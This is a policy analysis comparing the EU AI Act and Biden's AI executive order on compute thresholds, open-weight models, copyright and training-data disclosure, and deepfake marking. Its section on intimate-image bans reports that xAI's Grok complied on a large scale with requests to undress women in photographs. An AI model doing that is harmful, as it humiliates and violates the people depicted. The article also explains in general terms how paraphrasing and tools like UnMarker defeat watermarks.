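| General compute line | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Biological models | No separate line | 10²³ operations |
| Computing clusters | No duty to report | Report above 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Safety testing | Carry out evaluations and adversarial tests | Report red-team results |
| Dangerous capabilities | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Report any safety measures taken |
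| Theft of the model | Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Report protective measures |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | No separate duty |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Below the line |

Disclosure can still change what companies do, because a company that must describe its security to the government has a reason to improve it first. Officials who know about a danger can also warn others or use powers from other laws. Under the order, they would also have learned which companies were planning very large models and where the biggest computing clusters were. Under the Act, the Commission gets early notice of the models, but not of clusters that have not yet trained one.

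The EU's approach requires more of the regulator. An official can easily check whether a company has filed a report, but needs technical expertise to judge whether it has done enough about a risk that may never have caused harm. The AI Office's first information requests, in August 2026, included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers.

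### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. This helps researchers and small companies, which could not afford to train such models themselves. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

The AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. Their providers do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights alone reveal little about that data.

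To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must allow everyone to use, change and share the model. Under recital 103, a provider loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, for instance by charging for technical support. Putting the model on a public download site does not by itself count as making money.

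None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is available for download, but it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so Meta must meet all the duties by August 2027 unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk. These duties are demanding for an open-weight model because the provider has little control over it after release. Recital 112 of the Act says early notification is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance may be harder to ensure afterwards.

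The order had no special rules for open-weight models. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public on their risks and benefits and send the president a report with recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, published the report in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if necessary, but not to restrict open weights at that time. Developers of open-weight models still had to report under section 4.2 if their models exceeded the compute threshold, since the section made no exception for them.

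The EU was more lenient than the US with small open models and stricter with large ones. The US postponed the decision, which was reasonable when there was little evidence of harm, but a government cannot reverse a model's release if that evidence emerges later.

### The case against compute thresholds

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a company could match Llama 3.1 405B after two years with about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. A fixed threshold would miss this model, even though it was as capable as one the law covered.

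Article 51 of the Act addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, and it lists better algorithms as a possible reason. As of July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

A model can also improve after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often do better when they use more computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the Act's threshold nor the order's included computing at run time. Two models with the same training compute could therefore have very different abilities, depending on how much computing their users pay for.

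Distillation, in which a developer trains a much smaller model on a large model's answers, is another way to keep a strong model below the threshold. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on all of them. Training the small model takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁴ in total.

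The EU counts the compute used to produce synthetic data, which raises the total to about 8.6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. This is fourteen times the compute used for training alone but still below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the larger model, from which the small one gets much of its ability.

Other critics object to using compute as the measure at all. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that cites a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that compute is not the same as capability, and that factors other than capability affect risk. Cohere builds large models, so it has an interest in the question, but ESM3 supports its argument, since a specialised biology model could be more dangerous than a general chatbot with ten times the training compute. The think tank CERRE (2025) adds that thresholds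 based on a single measure depart from the Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and focused on how people use a system.

#### The replies

Supporters of thresholds mostly accept these limits. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends compute as the most suitable metric at present for finding models that deserve more scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Few alternatives have all these advantages. A regulator can count a model's users only after release, and can test its abilities only after at least some training. Even *Beyond Training* accepts that compute is a useful first filter, but denies that it can be used to govern what happens after training.

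This is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but a weaker reason to use it to decide which models are dangerous. The Act mostly avoids the second use, since a provider above the line can argue that its model is safe, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The provider's chance to argue matters more in the EU than it would have in the United States, where the developer of a harmless model above the line would only have had to submit a report. In the EU, that developer may need a full programme of tests and safeguards.

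According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regulator has an independent technical means of checking whether a company has reported its compute accurately or disclosed all its training runs. Regulators also cannot reliably detect a company that splits up its training to stay under a threshold. Outsiders could in principle verify compute, since chips, electricity bills and cloud contracts all leave records. The order's cluster reports would have helped a little, because officials would have known who owned enough machines for a large training run.

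### How many models exceed each line?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that, as of May 2025, were probably above the EU's lowest threshold of 10²³ operations. Some of these may not be general-purpose, and the count leaves out unannounced models.

In a separate count that runs to about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI found 33 models at or above 10²⁵ and could not rule out another 22. The 33 include OpenAI's GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, and two models from Mistral, the French start-up that France had wanted to shield from the EU's rules.

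These figures are uncertain because the companies with the most capable models increasingly withhold the numbers outsiders need, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes. When the size of a model or its dataset is secret, Epoch AI often has to infer compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The Commission does not have to rely on these estimates if companies notify it as the Act requires.

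Only two of the 33 models on the list have estimates above the US line of 10²⁶. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10²⁶, an estimate Epoch AI calls speculative. Grok-3 was the first known model above the line, and it came out in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump rescinded the order. So no company released a model known to exceed the general threshold while the order was in force. The reporting duty could still have applied during that time to models that companies were training or planning.

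The number is growing quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its most aggressive one. It expects more than 200 by 2030. The projection counts each major training run once, even if a company later makes several versions of the model from it.

This growth creates a difficulty for the EU because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the Act's threshold, used about a fiftieth of Grok-3's training compute, so many providers just above the threshold could argue that their models are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission could raise the threshold to avoid dealing with dozens of such arguments, but as algorithms improve, a model below the new threshold could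 soon be as capable as today's largest ones.

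## How did each deal with copyright and training data?

Developers train generative models on books, articles, pictures and songs. Most of these works are in copyright, and most are used without a licence. Rights holders say developers need permission and should pay, while developers say existing exceptions to copyright allow the copying.

The AI Act left copyright law unchanged but required providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Biden's order asked officials for advice and put no copyright duty on developers.

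### Opting out of data mining

The EU already had a relevant rule when ChatGPT appeared. The 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis to find patterns, trends and other information. Rights holders can opt out, and for online content they should do so in a form that software can read. Scientific research organisations have a separate exception that rights holders cannot opt out of.

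Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for using state-of-the-art technology to find and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. This implies that the data-mining exception can cover the training of AI models, which was far from obvious when the EU adopted the exception in 2019.

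The usual opt-out is robots.txt, a small file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. It suits a newspaper that runs its own site, but it is much less useful to a photographer whose customers have posted her pictures on hundreds of other sites, because the file applies to a web address rather than to a particular work. It also doesn't affect models that developers have already trained.

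The Code of Practice's copyright chapter turns the duty into specific commitments. Companies that sign it may not bypass paywalls when collecting web data, and must leave out sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent large-scale infringers. They must obey robots.txt and other established machine-readable opt-outs, take proportionate measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works in answers, and give rights holders a contact for complaints.

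### Models trained abroad

Copyright is territorial, so EU copyright law does not normally govern copying on a server in Virginia. Under recital 106 of the AI Act, however, anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU should meet the Act's duty to have a copyright policy, wherever the training took place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

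Developers object that this exports EU law. Supporters can reply that it is a condition for selling in Europe, like a safety standard for imported toys, and does not make training outside the EU illegal. That is a good policy argument, but the legal basis is weak. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, and Article 53 does not mention training abroad.

### The training-data template

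Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and the Commission published the form for it on 24 July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for different amounts of detail depending on where the data came from:

| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The main datasets, by name |
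| Licensed works | Limited information |
| Other private datasets | Names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages | The crawlers used, the collection period, the kinds of content and a list of the largest domains |
| Users' data | Minimal information about what the provider collected through its products |
| Output of other AI models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |

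The list of domains must include the top 10% by amount of content collected. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.

A developer that has copied text from a million domains must name 100,000 of them, which probably supplied most of the text. The list will include a national newspaper but not a local paper ranked 400,000th. Even the national newspaper will not learn which of its articles the developer used, because the form does not require developers to list individual works.

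Rights holders therefore object that the summaries are too coarse to prove anything in court. The European Commission replies that the law requires only a summary, which recital 107 describes as "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain. Rights holders can also ask a national court to order disclosure, but the court will usually want some evidence first, which the local paper does not have.

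Developers, by contrast, worry that a summary will reveal trade secrets. The data a company chooses, and the proportions it uses, can affect a model's quality as much as the model's design does. The form largely avoids this problem because providers do not have to disclose the exact mix. They report the amount of text, images or other material only by ticking one of three very broad ranges. The Commission did more to protect trade secrets than to help copyright holders prove that their work was used. The recital it relied on only partly supports that choice, since the summary is also meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

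The form also leaves out material that a chatbot looks up while answering, unless the model is also trained on it. Google's chatbot, Gemini, could fetch and summarise a publisher's articles every day without this appearing in the mandatory parts of the summary.

### How complete are the published summaries?

Few companies had published a summary of their training content by January 2026, five months after the duty to do so began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models. It reports four from other providers, and a similar but unlabelled file for Microsoft's Phi-4 model.

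All five documents were graded with a 242-item checklist. The transparency score covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct a document is, and the usefulness score covers how easily readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
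| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In the Phi-4 file, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary.

The high scores show that a small developer can fill in the form well. They are weaker evidence that the form works, because Blankvoort and colleagues could check what a company had disclosed but not what it had left out. Bria AI also had an easy task, since it trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires little detail. The big developers' silence in January may partly reflect the lack of any penalty before August 2026.

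### What European courts have decided

A summary helps rights holders only if the copying was illegal, and European courts have not settled whether it was. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had used his photographs in a dataset for AI training. According to the law firm Revera, the court relied on the exception for scientific research and left open whether the commercial exception also applied. A higher court in Hamburg upheld the dismissal in December 2025 and found that the commercial exception applied too, because the website's opt-out, written in ordinary English, had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

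In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in answer to simple prompts. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and were therefore unlawful copies themselves. It held that the data-mining exception did not apply, because the exception covers copies made for analysis, and storing lyrics in a form that users can retrieve goes beyond that. The judgment was open to appeal.

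The two results are compatible because LAION's case was about collecting data, whereas GEMA's was about what remained in the model afterwards. If other courts agree with both, developers could train on works whose owners have not opted out, but would have to stop their models from memorising them.

The EU's Court of Justice has its first generative AI case, brought by the Hungarian website operator Like Company against Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway, warning that some of his views were provisional. In his view, training involves copying, but applying the data-mining exception to it would neither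 conflict with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harm their owners.

An EU court adviser has warned that Google's Gemini may breach copyright rules by using publishers' articles to answer users' questions (Reuters, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules*, 2026). A ruling along these lines could force Google to pay for the articles.

### What the executive order asked for

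In his executive order, published in the Federal Register, Biden listed "novel intellectual property (IP) questions" among the problems to tackle and promised to protect inventors and creators. Section 5.2 gave most of this work to the US Patent and Trademark Office.

The Patent Office had 120 days to issue guidance on inventions made with the help of AI, and it did so on time, in February 2024. Under that guidance, people could patent such an invention if a human had contributed significantly to it. The office replaced the guidance in November 2025, and it now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and considers only whether a human conceived the invention.

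The order required the Patent Office to recommend possible executive actions on copyright to the president. The deadline was 270 days after the order or 180 days after the Copyright Office published a study, whichever came later. The Copyright Office had started the study before the order, and it belongs to the Library of Congress, outside the departments Biden was instructing.

The Copyright Office published the study in parts, starting with digital replicas of people in July 2024. The part on training came out in May 2025, nearly four months after Trump rescinded the order, so the Patent Office never had to make its recommendations.

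The Copyright Office's training report, released as a pre-publication version, concluded that some uses of copyrighted works in training would qualify as fair use and others would not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Research was most likely to qualify. Copying huge numbers of works, especially from pirate sites, to produce commercial content that competed with them was least likely to. The Office favoured letting a licensing market develop rather than having the government intervene. The report was only advisory, and the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Copyright Office the day after its release.

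### How US judges have applied fair use

That left the question to the courts. Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, a use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) reports that technology companies argue their systems study works to learn to create new content.

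#### Books

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on this argument within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training language models on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He also allowed Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought.

The piracy finding exposed Anthropic to damages of between $360 million and $72 billion. US law allows $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement, and roughly 480,000 books were at issue. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per book, and the settlement won approval in July 2026. The sum is a benchmark for piracy, since Alsup had already found the training lawful, though Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*,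 calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the thirteen authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought a better-prepared case would often succeed, because a model that can write endless romance novels may ruin the market for human ones even if it never copies a sentence, a harm now known as market dilution. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can produce books on that scale.

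#### Legal summaries

The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had trained its search tool for lawyers on headnotes from the legal database Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write these short summaries of points in a court's opinion. A trial judge ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, according to the ABA Journal, and the Third Circuit upheld the decision in September 2026.

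The appeals judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" because the company had used Westlaw's work to build a rival to Westlaw, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains. They ruled against Ross even though its users never saw the headnotes.

The judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. A general chatbot competes less directly with any one author's book than Ross's tool did with Westlaw, so developers have a reasonable answer to that reasoning. Their answer is weaker when a chatbot summarises the news for people who would otherwise have visited a newspaper's site.

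#### News articles

*The New York Times* and other publishers make this complaint in their case against OpenAI, where they claim rights to 10.8 million works. If every work qualified for a separate award, damages at the statutory minimum of $750 would come to $8.1 billion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge in New York had not yet ruled on fair use in early November 2026.

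The Justice Department sided with OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). A *Times* spokesperson replied that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for the content they use. The government's position is narrower than it sounds because it separates training from any infringing answers a model later produces, as the law professor Sag notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). Sag supports fair use and has filed his own brief.

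The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that a robust market for training licences already exists, so developers who do not pay cause real harm. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of argument. Owners lose licence fees only if the law entitles them to charge for training, which is the point in dispute.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Szpunar made much the same distinction under EU law five days later.

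## How did each address disinformation and deepfakes?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The call was a deepfake, a term for audio, video or images made or altered with AI that pass for real. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and paid a street magician $150 to turn it into speech with ElevenLabs software.

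The AI Act and the executive order both relied mainly on marking and labelling to deal with deepfakes. Neither applied to Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice, because the Act was not yet law and the order's section on synthetic content gave tasks only to officials. Authorities used older laws against him, with mixed results.

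The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million for lying about who was calling. The 9,581 calls displayed the phone number of a former state party chair who was helping a campaign to write in Biden's name. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 prohibits sending a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the message says, so Kramer could have received the same fine for using a human impressionist. Eighteen days after the calls, the FCC confirmed that an older law restricting "artificial or prerecorded" voices in phone calls covers AI voices.

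New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. He had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary, held in defiance of the national party, was a meaningless straw poll.

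The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and state election law, according to the court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Kramer did not appear in court. In November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he said he would not pay the voters or the FCC's fine. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled with the FCC for $1 million.

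### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the EU's main rules on synthetic content. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the date set in the 2024 text, but the July amendment gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to mark their output.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
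| 50(2) | Providers of generative systems | Mark output so that software can detect it | Standard editing and minor changes |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to them | None for ordinary businesses |
| 50(4) | Deployers who make deepfakes or publish certain AI-written texts | Disclose that the content is artificial | Lighter rule for art and satire; none for edited text |

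All four paragraphs also make exceptions for some law-enforcement uses. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The first paragraph covers AI agents as well as chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that books a table by phone should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is calling. Spam filters and translation tools need no notice because nobody converses with them.

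The second paragraph covers synthetic images, video, audio and text. The mark can be invisible, but it must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Correcting someone's spelling does not trigger the duty to mark content. Open-source systems are not exempt. Companies that release only a model, without a finished system around it, are not covered, though the Commission encourages them to help.

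The fourth paragraph concerns disinformation most directly. It requires deployers to tell people, in a way they can see or hear, that a deepfake is artificial, so the provider's invisible mark is not enough. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented flood victim would count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. The EU's Court of Justice could reject this broad reading, since the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

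The test is how the foreseeable audience will understand the content, even if the deployer intends no deception. That audience includes children or older people if they are likely to see it.

Films, satire and other evidently creative works must still disclose their deepfakes, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The disclosure must come no later than the audience's first exposure, so a line in the closing credits would probably be too late. The ordinary disclosure rule applies to works that both inform and entertain.

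AI-written text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper or propaganda site that meets these conditions can therefore use AI to draft its articles without telling readers, because the exception doesn't depend on whether the articles are true.

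#### The robocall under Article 50

If Kramer made the same call to Irish voters in December 2026, ElevenLabs would have to mark the audio, but people listening on the phone could not check the mark. It would mainly help investigators, though the security company Pindrop traced the fake Biden voice to ElevenLabs' software without one.

Kramer, as a paid consultant, would be a deployer and would have to disclose in the call that the voice was artificial. The disclosure would defeat his plan, since few people would then believe that Biden was calling them. If he ignored the duty, as seems likely, he would be liable under the Act as well as under any Irish law on elections or telephone calls.

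The phone company would have no duty under Article 50, because it only transmitted the call. A private citizen who made the same fake as a hobby would also have no duty. The European Commission applies the Act's exemption for private use even to deepfakes that people post on social media, so the person who posts one need not label it, although the provider must still mark the file.

### How watermarks work and fail

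A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself. For images, a developer typically trains one neural network to add a pattern too faint to see and another to detect it. Text has no equivalent of pixels that can be adjusted slightly, so the signal has to lie in the choice of words.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a simple method in 2023. Before a language model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves. The model then favours green tokens. Someone writing without the key would choose green about half the time, so a detector with the key can count the green tokens and measure how far the total is from chance:

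z = (green tokens − half of all tokens) ÷ √(all tokens ÷ 4)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is (140 − 100) ÷ √50, or about 5.7. Chance would produce a score that high less than once in ten million texts. But if someone paraphrases the passage enough to make half of the tokens random again, the expected green count falls to 120 and z to 2.8. Chance would produce that about once in 400 texts, which is far too often for a detector that checks millions of them. Short texts have the same problem, since a 20-token post with the same 70% share of green tokens scores only 1.8.

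Image watermarks survive compression and cropping better than text watermarks survive rewriting, but a determined attacker can remove many image watermarks. In 2025, Kassis and Hengartner at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool that does this without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method. It cut the detection rate for the most resistant methods they tested to at most 43%.

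People who run an open-weight model on their own computer may not need a tool to remove its watermark. The first public code for the image generator Stable Diffusion added the watermark in a separate step, which users could delete.

An attacker can also copy an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph. A politician caught on camera could then point to the mark as proof that the picture was fake.

### How signed metadata works and fails

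Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. It is easy to fake on its own, so developers add a digital signature. The software writes a record such as "generated by this AI tool at this time". It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

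The leading standard, C2PA, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Cameras can use it too, so a news agency can show that a picture came from its photographer's camera.

A signature is very hard to forge but easy to remove. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and the legal news site Mondaq notes in an article on a draft of the EU's code on marking that metadata can also disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. Most genuine pictures have no signature, so a missing one is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. A valid signature shows who signed the record, but that person may have photographed a staged scene.

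Watermarks and signed metadata have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both, as the EU asks in its code. A watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys metadata, but signed metadata can hold much more information and is harder to forge.

### The EU's code on marking and labelling

The code appeared on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the duties began. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed. It is separate from the 2025 code for general-purpose models.

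Providers who sign the first section commit to both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Slaughter and May explain that the code generally requires several layers because no single technique currently meets the legal standard. Providers may also keep a log or "fingerprints" of what their systems generate, to recognise copies later. The code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, writes that only C2PA meets the criteria.

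The second section sets out how deployers should design and place labels for deepfakes and public-interest texts, and includes an optional EU icon in three versions.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Those who decline must demonstrate compliance another way and may face more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Nobody has to mark content that was available before August 2026.

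The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories account for a large part of the general chatbot market. The list does not include the image generator Midjourney, Elon Musk's xAI or ElevenLabs. Companies that are not on the list may still mark their output. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names ElevenLabs among the partners for Google's watermark, SynthID.

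The 192 signatories of the deployers' section include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, several Baltic and Greek news sites and the National Bank of Romania. No political party appears to be among them, although parties and their consultants are the deployers who matter most in an election.

Meta signed but warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land (2026) reported. Meta has an obvious interest in fewer rules, but the concern is reasonable. If most pictures online carry an AI label because someone adjusted the background, users will learn to ignore it. The Commission's guidelines reduce this risk by excluding colour correction, noise removal and other minor edits.

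### Bans on making intimate images

The 2024 text of the AI Act treated a fake nude of a real woman like any other deepfake, requiring anyone who made it professionally to label it. A label does almost nothing for the victim, who is humiliated whether or not anyone believes the picture is real.

In early 2026, users of X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it complied on a huge scale, causing an international scandal. The July amendment expanded the Act's list of prohibited practices to cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have been in force since 2 December 2026.

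Providers may not sell a system intended to make the banned material, such as a "nudification" app. They also may not sell a general system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if it lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests safeguards such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and checking its output. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make such material.

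The Act leaves two notable gaps. The ban on intimate images covers only pictures that reveal intimate parts or depict sexually explicit activity, so it excludes realistic images of a real woman in a bikini, which made up much of what Grok's users requested. The ban on use also applies only to deployers, so a teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image of a classmate is a matter for national criminal law. The Act mainly targets the app's provider, which is sensible because one provider can serve thousands of abusers.

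### Why platforms have a separate law

Most deepfakes reach their audience through social media, yet Article 50 does not require platforms to label what their users post. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve labels and help people detect AI content.

The EU already had a law for platforms, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires them to let users report illegal content and to act on valid reports. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The law lists marking deepfakes prominently as one way to do this, but a platform may choose other measures if they address the risk well enough. This makes the duty less definite than the one in Article 50 of the AI Act.

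This division is practical because a platform can measure how widely a video has spread and limit its spread, but often cannot tell how it was made. The AI provider can mark the video at its source but has no control over where it goes. However, the provider's mark helps users only if the platform reads it and displays a notice, which the AI Act does not require.

Grok belongs to both categories because it is an AI system embedded in a very large platform. Under the amended Act, the Commission supervises such systems itself, starting from the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok under that law in January 2026, almost a year before the new bans applied.

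### What section 4.5 asked for

Biden's order promised to help Americans "determine when content is generated using AI and when it is not". Section 4.5 set out three steps towards this, each depending on the one before.

The US executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days, until 26 June 2024, to report on methods for tracking the origin of content, labelling and detecting synthetic content, and preventing generative AI from producing child abuse material or intimate images of real people. The Secretary then had 180 days to write guidance on these methods. After that, the White House budget office had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they published. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council was to consider changing government purchasing rules to reflect the guidance.

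If the agencies had taken all the time their deadlines allowed, the instructions on government content would have come in June 2025, five months after Trump rescinded the order.

NIST did the technical work. Its report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), came out as a draft in April 2024 and in final form that November. It compares watermarks, metadata and detection software, and reviews ways to stop models from producing sexual abuse material, such as filtering training data and checking outputs against known images. It finds no complete solution. The report is useful to engineers, but no company had to follow it.

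The last step would have let people check that a video really came from the White House or a health agency. Signed metadata works well for this because an honest publisher has good reason to keep the signature intact. It would not have helped in New Hampshire, where people heard a supposed campaign message over a phone line, which carries no signature they could check.

### How free-speech law limits US rules

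No statute let Biden order every AI company to label its output, so he would have needed Congress to pass one. But Congress and the states are bound by the First Amendment, which protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals. The government can punish fraud and defamation, but it usually cannot punish a statement just for being untrue.

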